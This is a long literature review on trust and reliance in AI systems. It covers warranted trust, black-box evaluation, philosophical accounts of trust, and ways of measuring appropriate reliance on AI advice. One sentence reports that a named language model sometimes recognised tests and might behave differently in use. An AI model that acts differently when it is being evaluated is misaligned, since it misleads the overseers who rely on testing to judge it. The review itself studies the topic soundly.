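Miller recommends a design from an experiment by Huber and others. Participants learn about two programs of different quality with the help of an explanation. For each new task, they then choose which program will do it before seeing its answer. If the explanation works, they should choose the better program more often. They must also have something to lose by choosing badly.

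The test shows whether trust responds to a model's ability, but not whether the level of trust matches that ability, because trust can be partly warranted and still too high. The same is true of comparisons between reliable and unreliable systems in automation research.

### Trust from reasoning and trust from results

Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's visible reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses.

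Intrinsic trust requires that the user understand how the model really reasons, and that this reasoning match the user's ideas about how one ought to reason about the problem. An explanation must therefore be faithful to the model's reasoning, not merely plausible. It must also address something the user has a view on. For example, a reader may be sure that the number of commas in a review should not affect its rating, and an explanation can show whether it does. But a layperson cannot have intrinsic trust in a small decision tree for a specialist medical problem, however easy it is to follow, because they do not know what good reasoning about the problem would look like.

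The doctors in the pneumonia project did have such ideas, so their distrust was warranted when they saw how the model treated asthma. But a match between a model's reasoning and the user's expectations is good evidence only if those expectations are sound. Tapestry's employees found reasons to reject a simple formula's good recommendations, and a doctor with a mistaken theory might trust a model because it makes the same mistake.

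Extrinsic trust requires a sound evaluation but not an explanation. The evidence may be an expert's verdict, the model's record in use, or its score on test cases with known answers. The test cases must resemble those the model will meet, the world must not change much in the meantime, and the score must measure whether the model fulfils the contract in question. For example, average accuracy provides little evidence of whether a model discriminates by race. A more direct test is to compare its performance on large groups of people of different races.

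Simulatability has a limited place in this scheme. Because the goal of trust is to anticipate a model's behaviour, Jacovi and colleagues accept that asking people to predict its outputs can help show whether trust has met that goal. But trust has to be assumed, because the test does not detect it. Someone who knows a model's faults may predict its outputs perfectly and refuse to use it because of those faults. Predicting single outputs also does not test contracts such as keeping personal data private. And people may predict well because of a feature of the display that will be absent elsewhere, so Jacovi and colleagues call it dangerous to rely on simulatability alone.

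### Is interpretability necessary?

Good results can justify trust by themselves, so people may not need to see inside a model. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that being able to run the model as a black box is both necessary and sufficient. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Patients with a new pacemaker check their own pulse at first and gradually learn to trust it.

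Shen distinguishes four levels of access to a model:

| Level | What the person can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because they don't know the model exists |
| 1 | Run the model to a limited extent |
| 2 | Run it at will on any input, without seeing inside |
| 3 | Run it at will and see how it works |

He adopts the idea of contracts, but defines a contract as a set of tasks that a computer could score from the model's behaviour on some data. Trustworthiness is then a probability:

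P(the model keeps the contract | the evidence about its behaviour)

A person with level 2 access can run the model on any data and score any task, which is sufficient to gather the evidence needed to judge any contract. Level 3 adds only a view of the model's internals, which is therefore not necessary for judging a contract.

Shen compares models with other complex things to show that seeing inside a model is not enough to justify trusting it. Programmers may trust a short program after reading it, but they test a long one. Regulators want trials of a drug as well as a theory of how it works. Some programs even behave in ways that nobody can determine without running them.

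The argument that black-box access is sufficient is valid, but its conclusion follows mostly from the definition of a contract. If a contract is something that a computer can score from a model's behaviour, observing that behaviour must be enough. Shen admits that moral principles are hard to put in this form, but thinks people should try anyway.

Running a model also doesn't show whether its answers are right. The bank can run its formula on Daniel's application a thousand times and get 92 each time. To find out whether 92 is too high, it needs to know what happened to applicants like him, which it can't learn even with full access to the formula.

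This matters most when the cases a model is used on differ from the cases it was tested on. Shen separates estimation, in which people can test the model on the kind of data it will be used on, from inference, in which they have to reason from indirect evidence. Suppose a model diagnoses 900 of 1,000 scans correctly at one hospital. Its accuracy on similar scans there is probably within two percentage points of 90%. If it had diagnosed 45 of 50 correctly, the margin would be about eight points. Testing another 10,000 scans from the same hospital would narrow the margin, but it would not measure the model's accuracy at a second hospital with different patients and scanners. Shen reports that people often made the mistake of assuming that early medical models would be as accurate in new settings as they were in tests.

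The pneumonia models are a hard case for Shen, because nobody had data on what would happen if hospitals sent patients with asthma home, and the researchers found the danger by reading a model. Shen could point out that someone with only black-box access could have entered the same patient with and without asthma and seen that the model predicted a lower risk with it, but that person would have had to think of asthma first.

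Shen concedes that interpretability can reveal faults with little or no data, and before anyone has said exactly what they want from a model. He also thinks that faulty reasoning is much stronger evidence that a model will fail than sensible reasoning is that it will do well. For example, an image classifier that recognizes chocolate sauce by the spoon beside it will probably miss sauce without a spoon.

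His claim that black-box access is necessary is also narrower than his title suggests. In the text he limits it to "many real problems" and allows that looking inside can be enough when the model and the contract are simple. The claim is also about judging whether a model is trustworthy, which people can do without when they trust something. Most people who trust a pacemaker have never tested one and depend on others who have.

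People can trust a black box. The account by Jacovi and colleagues allows for this, since extrinsic trust doesn't require any view of the model's reasoning. But black-box testing has become less conclusive for the newest language models. If a model can recognize a test, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did, it may behave differently in use, and repeating the test won't show the difference.

### Trusting or only relying

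Shen argues that people should judge AI as a tool rather than treat it like a person, because a program always gives the same output for the same input and settings and has no moral responsibility. Some philosophers go further and say that people can rely on a machine but never trust it.

The distinction between trust and mere reliance goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier, who in 1986 described trust as reliance on another person's goodwill. In her example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular walks to tell the time. If he had overslept, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) applies this idea to machines by asking what it would mean to feel betrayed by a car.

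Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. Rational accounts define trust as a prediction, usually based on someone's past conduct. Affective accounts add a belief in the other's goodwill, and normative accounts add a belief that the other has an obligation. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarizes a 2020 paper in which Mark Ryan argues that the rational account describes only reliance. Ryan gives the example of a sexist employer who treats women well because he fears public disapproval. His employees can predict that he will behave, but Ryan denies that they trust him. He concludes that people can only rely on AI, because it has neither goodwill nor obligations. Hatherley (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about medicine in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, arguing that an AI system has no motive to act in a patient's interest.

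This objection applies especially to contractual trust. Jacovi and colleagues took the idea from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, who analysed trust as expecting someone to meet a commitment. Yet *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites Hawley's work when it describes the view that machines can't be trusted because they can't make commitments. Jacovi and colleagues avoid the problem by placing the obligation on the developer, so if the bank's model breaks its contract with Carla, it is the bank that has let her down.

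One reply is that people trust those behind the machine. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) proposes a "duality of trust", in which people rely on a technology and trust its supplier. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) widens this to the institutions and professionals around a system, and notes that people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may rationally distrust a system that meets every formal requirement. Jacovi and colleagues exclude trust in the developer from their definition because they class it as trust between people. That keeps the definition simple, but it means it can't be used to judge whether distrust based on a company's past conduct is warranted.

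Jacovi and colleagues also reply that people attribute intentions to AI and so have an attitude towards it that is more than reliance. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, cite evidence for this. In one study, participants said that "I trust the AI" was a natural thing to say, but "I trust the moon" was not. This shows that people think of AI as something they can trust, but not that they are right to. Everett and colleagues accept that trust in AI may strictly be a conceptual mistake, but argue that psychologists need the concept anyway to understand how people use these systems.

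*Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario 2025, in the 2026 volume of *Minds and Machines*) treats reliance as the basic relation and trust as a measure of it, much as speed is a measure of movement. Most philosophers instead treat trust as reliance plus something extra. In Ferrario's account, to rely on a system is to act on the supposition that it will do something. A person who relies on a system trusts it more when they monitor it less and are more confident that it will succeed.

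Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to detect COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob accepts its correct predictions and rejects its wrong ones. But he keeps consulting the documentation, interrupts colleagues for second opinions, and has asked an engineer to build him a special display. Other specialists rely on the system just as appropriately with far less effort. On Ferrario's account, they trust it more, and their reliance is more efficient. Bob's checking may eventually teach him when the system is accurate, which would let him check less. Even if hospital rules require him to keep checking, his trust can grow as he becomes more confident.

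Ferrario wants reliance to be appropriate, efficient and calibrated, which means that the system's real capabilities should cause the reliance. This keeps the causal idea behind warranted trust but applies it to behaviour. Researchers can change a system's capabilities and see whether reliance changes too, without first agreeing on what trust is. The proposal also does not depend on the concepts of goodwill and betrayal. It draws on the older idea that trusting people means not monitoring them, which *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) describes as essential to philosophical accounts of trust.

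Ferrario's account has some odd consequences. In Lee and See's theory, a plant operator can trust an automatic controller and still run the heater by hand. On Ferrario's account, the operator isn't relying on the controller, so there is no trust to measure. The account also seems to imply that an exhausted doctor who accepts a prediction without checking it trusts the system more than a rested colleague who checks, even if the exhausted doctor thinks no better of it. Counting confidence as well as monitoring reduces this problem, but researchers would then have to measure an attitude after all. Ferrario acknowledges that the theory of how people form this confidence needs more work and that nobody has tested the quantitative model systematically.

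Some of the dispute is about words. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) uses "reliance without trust" for what Ferrario, who co-wrote that review, can describe as reliance with a level of trust close to zero. The important thing in an experiment is to record what people think of a system separately from what they do with it.

### Sixty-five papers and their definitions

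*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 65 papers, selected from 1,697 articles found in a search for work published between 2012 and June 2022. The most common terms in these papers were "calibrated trust" (16 papers), "appropriate reliance" (8) and "warranted trust" (6), and many researchers used such terms interchangeably.

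Even "appropriate trust" had several meanings. Some researchers defined it as a match between how well people think a system performs and how well it actually performs. Others defined it as the share of tasks on which people followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice, which is a measure of behaviour. One paper defined it as the amount of work people handed over to the machine minus the ideal amount. Another used "justified trust" to mean the ability to predict a model's output, which is simulatability.

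Mehrotra and colleagues try to clarify the terms by sorting them into beliefs, intentions and actions. They define appropriate trust as a belief about a system's trustworthiness that matches its actual trustworthiness. They reserve "well-placed trust" for intentions and "justified trust" for actions.

They illustrate this with Mary, who has an accurate satellite navigation system but doubts its accuracy. Her belief is wrong, so she lacks appropriate trust. She plans to use the system on an unfamiliar route anyway, which makes her trust well placed. Halfway there she recognizes a landmark and switches the system off because she thinks it is bad, which makes her behaviour unjustified. A researcher could therefore reach three different verdicts, depending on whether they assessed her belief, her intention or her behaviour.

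Mehrotra and colleagues also separate appropriate trust from warranted trust. If an attractive website leads a customer to trust a shop exactly as much as it deserves, they call the trust appropriate, even though the website's design caused it. Jacovi and colleagues designed their definition of warranted trust to exclude this case.

The review also suggests that some experiments may not have measured trust. About 78% of the user studies included some kind of risk, most often points that participants could win or lose. Only one used a dangerous task, taking apart batteries for recycling. The studies without risk did not meet Jacovi and colleagues' first condition for trust. Most definitions also covered only a system's ability and left out integrity and benevolence, which matter in trust between people. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a later review of research on AI ethics and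 fairness, still found the meaning of trustworthiness to be "contested terrain".

An experiment can succeed under one definition and fail under another. Suppose a loan officer who is right 70% of the time uses a model that is right 80% of the time. She correctly believes the 80% figure and follows the model on all 100 applications. Her trust is appropriate by Mehrotra and colleagues' definition, because her belief matches the model's performance. If she can't tell which cases the model gets wrong, delegating every decision to it is also ideal. But her trust is unwarranted if she got the figure from an advertisement that would have carried it whatever the model's accuracy. Her reliance was also not appropriate, because she accepted all 20 of the model's mistakes.

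## Measuring appropriate reliance, 2023 to 2026

People rely on a model appropriately when they follow its good advice and reject its mistakes. Most people follow some of a model's advice and reject the rest, and researchers want to measure how close this comes to appropriate reliance. Researchers can most easily record how often people agree with a model, how often they switch to its answer and how much they say they trust it, but none of these measures shows whether people follow the right advice.

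In the earlier example of 100 loan applications, an officer and a model are both right about 60, only the model is right about 20, only the officer is right about 10, and both are wrong about 10. They disagree about 30. Suppose three officers, Irena, Tomas and Olga, all start with that officer's answers. Each switches to the model's answer on 20 of the 30 disagreements and keeps every answer that the model agrees with.

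| | Irena | Tomas | Olga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (of 20) | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| Switches to wrong advice (of 10) | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Switching rate | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Final agreement with the model | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Final accuracy | 78% | 90% | 70% |

Tomas and Olga have identical switching and agreement rates, even though Tomas takes only good advice and Olga accepts every model mistake she had at first avoided. Final accuracy differs among the three officers, but it depends on skill as well as reliance. An officer who got 78 applications right alone and then ignored the model would have the same final accuracy as Irena.

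Questionnaires are also limited because people don't always do what they say. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more trust in an AI and a stronger intention to believe it also followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), so their scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation. Even if the correlation were perfect, the scores would predict only how often people follow advice, not whether they are right to follow it.

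### The eight cases

A decision made with advice can go one of eight ways, because the person's first answer, the advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis describe three views of how to classify these cases. The traditional view, as they call it, compares only the advice with the final answer. The appropriateness view, from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), also includes the first answer. The dominance view, which Federico Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023, classifies cases by whether the technology's influence over the person did good or harm.

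| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Irena's cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 6 |
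| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 4 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Left out | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial reliance | 60 |

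Under the traditional view, Irena relied appropriately on the model for the 60 applications that she had already judged correctly. The ten that both got wrong count as over-reliance, although the model's advice only confirmed mistakes she had made by herself. Schemmer and colleagues think it matters, especially ethically, whether an AI's advice led someone into an error or the person would have made it anyway.

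They therefore leave out the four cases in which the person's first answer and the advice are the same. If her final answer is the same too, nobody can tell whether she relied on the model or on herself. If she ends up with a different answer, she has worked something out, which is useful but isn't reliance.

This exclusion works well only for yes-or-no decisions. When there are more options, a doctor and a model may both be wrong about a patient but name different diseases. If the doctor then replaces her harmless error with the model's dangerous one, the advice has influenced her, but the appropriateness view's four cases do not include this one.

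The dominance view covers all eight cases, but its labels can be confusing. Under this view, a person who gives up a wrong answer to follow correct advice shows "beneficial over-reliance", whereas under the other two views this is a success.

These choices can change the results a great deal. Irena accepted 16 of the 20 pieces of wrong advice, so her over-reliance rate is 80% on the traditional view. If we count only the ten applications she had first judged correctly, she accepted wrong advice on six, and the rate is 60%. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides the same six errors by all 30 disagreements, for a rate of 20%. A reader who compares over-reliance rates across studies needs to check the denominator used in each.

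### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues use the four remaining cases to define two measures:

relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Irena's relative AI reliance is 14/20 = 0.70, and her relative self-reliance is 4/10 = 0.40. She gets 60 + 14 + 4 = 78 decisions right, fewer than the 80 the model gets right alone. If she could tell good advice from bad every time, both measures would be 1 and she would get 90 right.

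Schemmer and colleagues call the pair of measures the "appropriateness of reliance". They reserve "appropriate reliance" for complementary performance, which Irena doesn't achieve. To beat the model, she would have to reject more wrong advice than right, but she rejected four pieces of wrong advice and six of right advice. She still beats her unaided score of 70, because switching gained her 14 right answers and lost her six.

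The researchers tried the measures in an experiment on fake hotel reviews. They analysed data from 199 people, who judged whether each of 16 reviews was genuine, saw a model's advice and could then change their answer. Participants earned a fixed fee plus 12 cents for each right answer. The model was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right exactly half the time, so that everyone would see plenty of bad advice. About half of the participants also saw LIME's explanations, shown as highlighted words.

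| | Advice only | Advice and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Explanations raised relative AI reliance (t = −1.95, p = 0.05) but did not significantly change relative self-reliance (t = 0.61, p = 0.54). Advice slightly lowered accuracy in the first group and slightly raised it in the second (p = 0.02 for the difference), but neither group achieved complementary performance.

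Schemmer and colleagues argue that explanations did more than make people accept more advice, because that alone would have significantly reduced relative self-reliance. The experiment was too small to settle this. Relative self-reliance fell by 2.4 points, and the t value implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about ten points to a rise of about five. The true fall could therefore be as large as the nine-point gain in relative AI reliance.

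Without explanations, people accepted 28.1% of wrong advice and 29.6% of right advice, so they could hardly tell the two apart and mostly kept their first answer whatever the model advised. The paper nevertheless takes their high relative self-reliance, meaning that they kept 71.9% of their right answers against wrong advice, as a sign that they could recognize wrong advice. With explanations, people accepted 30.5% of wrong advice and 38.9% of right advice. That gap is wider, but the paper reports no test of the increase.

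Explanations changed people's behaviour but barely changed their trust, so the questionnaire alone would not have shown the effect. People who trusted the AI more accepted more of its good advice (higher relative AI reliance, z = 3.19) and more of its bad advice (lower relative self-reliance, z = −3.08).

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows why both measures are necessary. Explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, a result that by itself would favor using examples. But relative self-reliance was 1.0 to 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation (95% confidence interval).

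A combined score can hide the same problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI that drew on more than one kind of data. Explanations in ordinary language raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it broke its advice down by kind of data. Yet people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%, p = 0.515), so the gain came from cases where the advice was right. According to the paper, the higher score should not be taken to mean that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

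Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, offers a way to separate the two things that these scores combine. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to cases in which the person and the AI first disagree. The hit rate is the share of right advice that people accept, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that they accept. For yes-or-no decisions, these are relative AI reliance and one minus relative self-reliance. The standard measure of how well someone tells the two kinds of advice apart is

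d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Irena accepts 70% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, so her d′ is 0.52 − 0.25 = 0.27. If she accepted 70% and 30%, it would be 1.05. A second number, the response bias, captures her general readiness to accept advice of either kind. An intervention that merely makes people more agreeable changes the bias and leaves d′ alone.

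All these measures need the person's first answer, and asking for it changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues point out that people who have already committed to an answer may hold on to it, which could explain why relative AI reliance was so low in their experiment. Buçinca and colleagues used the same step to make people think before they saw advice. Many workplaces also show the advice straight away, so there is no first answer to record. For such data, *Beyond AI advice* estimates how often people accepted advice by comparing them with a group that had no AI. This avoids changing the task, but it works only for groups, since nobody knows what a particular person would have answered alone.

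### The rational benchmark

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) begins with a contradiction in the usual way of counting errors. When a person and a model together do worse than the model alone, the person seems to have relied on it too little. But researchers often find that most of the errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that the person relied on it too much. Irena, for example, would have done better to follow the model every time, yet on the traditional view 16 of her 22 errors are over-reliance.

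Their solution is to separate how often a person follows the model from which cases she follows it on. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she goes with the model, so Irena's is 20 out of 30. Then they compare her with a rational decision-maker, an imaginary person who sees the same application, the same first answer and the same advice, and always picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. This takes four scores:

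- The baseline is the better of always following the model and always following the person: here, 80.
- The benchmark is the rational decision-maker's score. Suppose for now that the applications contain enough clues to settle every disagreement correctly, so that it is 90.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score that the rational decision-maker could get with the same reliance level as the real person.
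- The last is the real person's score.

The loss then splits into two parts, both measured against what the collaboration could have gained:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Irena follows the model in 20 disagreements, as many as the rational decision-maker would, so her constrained benchmark is 90 and her reliance loss is 0. Her discrimination loss, which comes from following the model on the wrong applications, is (90 − 78) / 10 = 1.2. It exceeds 1 because she lost 12 when the collaboration could have gained only 10, which left her below the baseline.

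Suppose a fourth officer, Pavel, follows the model in 26 of the 30 disagreements. He accepts its advice in 18 of the 20 cases where it is right and eight of the ten where it is wrong, and gets 80 decisions right overall. Anyone who follows the model 26 times must accept at least six mistakes, so his constrained benchmark is 84. His reliance loss is 0.6 and his discrimination loss is 0.4. Telling Pavel how often the model is wrong might make him follow it less, but that would be little help to Irena, who needs to know which applications the model gets wrong.

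The benchmark is seldom as high as 90, because the rational decision-maker doesn't know the right answers in advance. Suppose that the only useful clue is whether the applicant has a salary:

| | Disagreements | Model right | Officer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Self-employed | 12 | 5 | 7 |

The best policy is to follow the model for salaried applicants and the officer for the self-employed. This gets 60 + 15 + 7 = 82 applications right. Under this policy, the officer accepts wrong advice three times and rejects right advice five times, so relative AI reliance is 0.75 and relative self-reliance is 0.70. Nobody with the same information could do better, although these scores may seem to leave plenty of room for improvement. Schemmer and colleagues similarly acknowledge that random errors, which follow no pattern, put perfect scores out of reach.

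Measuring the loss from errors has another advantage. When a person and a model are equally likely to be right about a case, it makes no difference which one the person follows, and Guo and colleagues' measure counts neither choice as a loss. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance weight such a case the same as one where the model was almost certainly right.

### Three experiments reanalysed

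Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from three earlier experiments. The first was Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews. Always following the model beat nearly every group of participants, and the rational decision-maker did only slightly better. Since people had so little to add, the experiment could hardly have produced complementary performance with any explanation. Participants who saw the model's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap of important words, but the two groups had similar reliance losses.

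The second was Bansal and colleagues' test with law-school admission questions, which had produced complementary performance. The reanalysis shows that people achieved only a small part of the possible gain. They followed the model somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they caused such over-reliance, but nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss. This supports using explanations to help people see when a model is likely to fail, rather than trying to adjust their general level of trust.

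In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some gave their own prediction before they saw the model's, and others saw the model's from the start. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that answering first reduced the reliance loss and slightly increased the discrimination loss. This agrees with the study by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people who were made to think first apparently rejected more good advice along with the bad.

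The benchmark is hard to calculate for real data. No two hotel reviews are the same, so an experiment can't measure how often the model is right about identical reviews. For their main results, Guo and colleagues let the rational decision-maker learn from the outcomes of the very cases being judged. This gives an upper limit on the benchmark, so the gap between real and ideal decisions is probably smaller than their charts show. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a lower limit, and reached the same conclusions.

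The method also assumes that people choose between their own answer and the model's, so it doesn't yet cover numerical estimates, where most people compromise between the two. It doesn't show why someone has a high discrimination loss either. Irena may misjudge whether the model is right or whether she is.

### Experiments that leave out the problem

Comparing participants with a rational decision-maker is fair only if they were given the information one would need. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, found that most experiments don't provide it. Hullman and Hartline also worked on the rational benchmark. Researchers should judge a decision by what the person knew, not by how it turned out. Taking an umbrella is a good decision when the forecast gives a high chance of rain, even if the day stays dry.

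Participants can work out the best choice only if they know which outcomes could occur, what they can choose and how the researchers will score each choice, and have enough information to work out how likely each outcome is. In one of Hullman and colleagues' invented examples, people decide whether to book flights with help from an AI that predicts delays. They learn that the AI is right 80% of the time and see its confidence in each prediction, but they aren't told how common delays are. Those who also see explanations follow wrong predictions more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. Hullman and colleagues object that the researchers have no grounds for calling these choices mistakes, because the participants didn't have enough information to work out the best choice.

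A review examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, participants faced an uncertain question that had a right answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Ten of the 39 (26%) gave participants enough information, seven in every condition and three in only some. In 25 of the 39, the researchers analysed decisions by a different rule from the one that determined participants' pay.

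Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, though too recent for this survey, has the same weakness. They gave participants a general idea of the AI but no figures for its performance, then showed them advice that was right half the time. A participant who correctly assumed that the model was normally good would have had a sensible reason to accept most of its advice. She would have scored low on relative self-reliance, and the measure would not distinguish her from a careless participant.

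According to Hullman and colleagues, researchers who randomly assign people to groups in such experiments can still show that explanations changed what people did or how often they were right. But they can't conclude from this that people in one group decided badly.

### What researchers have measured

For their 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by people's behaviour. Most had appeared between 2023 and 2025. Ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. These were the most common measures:

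| Measure | Studies |
|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 8 |
| Switching rate | 8 |
| Accuracy when the first answer and the advice differed | 5 |

Irena's score on the last of these would be 18 out of 30, or 60%. More studies measured over-reliance than under-reliance, so some could report that an intervention made people accept wrong advice less often without testing whether it also made them reject correct advice more often. Many studies added questionnaires, most often about people's confidence in their decisions.

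Twenty of the 22 studies recruited lay people or online workers, with about 309 participants on average. Around 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven simulated the AI instead of building one. Raees and Papangelis doubt that the results carry over to professionals. A radiologist knows more about scans than an online worker and faces consequences for missing a tumour, so both measures could differ considerably in a hospital. Most of the studies also treated reliance as fixed, although people may change how they use a system as they get to know it.

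On what helps, the review found mixed results:

| Effect on appropriate reliance | Interventions and conditions |
|---|---|
| Positive | Making people think before they see advice; second opinions; explanations that reason deductively; making advice less effort to check |
| Negative | Harder tasks; a poor first impression of the AI; having people assess their own ability; knowledge of the subject |
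| None | Explanations based on examples or on features; showing the AI's uncertainty |

This is a weak basis for choosing an intervention. Most of the entries rest on one or two studies, which used different measures and tasks. Buçinca and colleagues' thinking steps are listed as positive because people accepted wrong advice less often, but the steps did not significantly raise overall accuracy. An entry under "none" may combine two effects that cancel out. In the 2024 experiment, for instance, examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance. Knowledge of the subject is listed as harmful because of a single study of people identifying birds, which provides little evidence about experts in general.

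### Problems without a known answer

Every measure so far depends on someone knowing the right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that this makes the measures unsuitable for many decisions in which people now use AI. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury.

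If the hiker had first favoured the right-hand path, this would count as a success under relative AI reliance, because she would have replaced a wrong belief about which path was shorter with a correct one. Her trust in the tool's measurements was also warranted. But which path was shorter was only a small part of her decision.

Benk and Sokol distinguish between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, such as a bet on a die, people can list all the options and everything that might happen. In a large-world problem, they can't, and may not even know exactly what they want. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose theory of rational choice underlies benchmarks such as the one by Guo and colleagues, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory to large-world problems.

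Benk and Sokol object to trust calibration, the matching of trust to what a system can do, on the same grounds as appropriate reliance. Both concepts assume that there is a correct answer to compare the advice with, and that the standard for judging advice stays the same, although a conversation with an AI may change what a person wants. Both also reduce the decision to accepting or rejecting a recommendation. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone more experienced. Before choosing a strategy, a person has to work out what her goals and options are, and Benk and Sokol want researchers to study how AI could help with that. They accept that the existing measures suit well-defined problems, and say that Guo and colleagues' framework works only when the problem is already settled.

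The best reply comes from Hullman and colleagues, who agree that researchers may want to study open-ended decisions but point out that such research can only describe what people did. To claim that someone relied too much on advice, a researcher needs a standard that the person could have met. Benk and Sokol answer that this requirement excludes the situations that matter most. But their own proposal needs a standard too. They would judge a decision by whether it reflected the person's goals and used a suitable strategy, so somebody has to establish what the goals were and which strategies were suitable.

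Decision theory can also account for the hiker's case, because it does not require a score based only on distance. A researcher who knew that the hiker cared about shelter and safety could include both in the score, and could add waiting and turning back to the options. By that standard, "go left" might have been bad advice, even though the left path was shorter. The tool answered too narrow a question, and a study with a better score could detect this.

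The objection is stronger when people don't know what they want until they have thought about it, or when the advice itself changes their aims. No score that a researcher fixes in advance would then be fair. Hullman and colleagues suggest first exploring what people value in a situation, then giving those values to new participants as part of a defined problem. This should work for hikers, who mostly want to get home dry and uninjured. It is less promising for someone who asks an AI whether to leave a marriage, because another person's values can't replace hers.

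Researchers can still study reliance on personal and moral advice, where there may be no single correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines which AI advisors people choose when an advisor's recommendation, its reasoning about values, or both agree with their own. An experiment like this can show whether people prefer an advisor that reaches their conclusion for reasons they reject to one that shares their values but recommends something else. Researchers don't have to classify either choice as over-reliance.

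## Trust and reliance on language-model assistants, 2023 to 2026

People ask the same chatbot about a marriage, a tax form, a rash and a line of code, which makes it hard for them to know how much to trust it. A bank's lending formula does one job, so a loan officer can learn how often it is right by comparing its estimates with what borrowers later did. A language model's accuracy varies by subject, but its prose reads equally well on the subjects where it is reliable and those where it is poor.

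A language model also usually gives reasons for its answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses "explanation" in the everyday sense of details that support an answer. These details need not be faithful to how the model reached the answer. But many of the 16 people the researchers watched using ChatGPT took them as at least partly faithful, especially those who knew little about language models.

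Checking an answer can take as much work as finding it. For example, the surest way to check a summary of a contract is to read the contract, which the user hoped to avoid. Some people instead judge an answer by how it sounds. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an earlier study in which several participants considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

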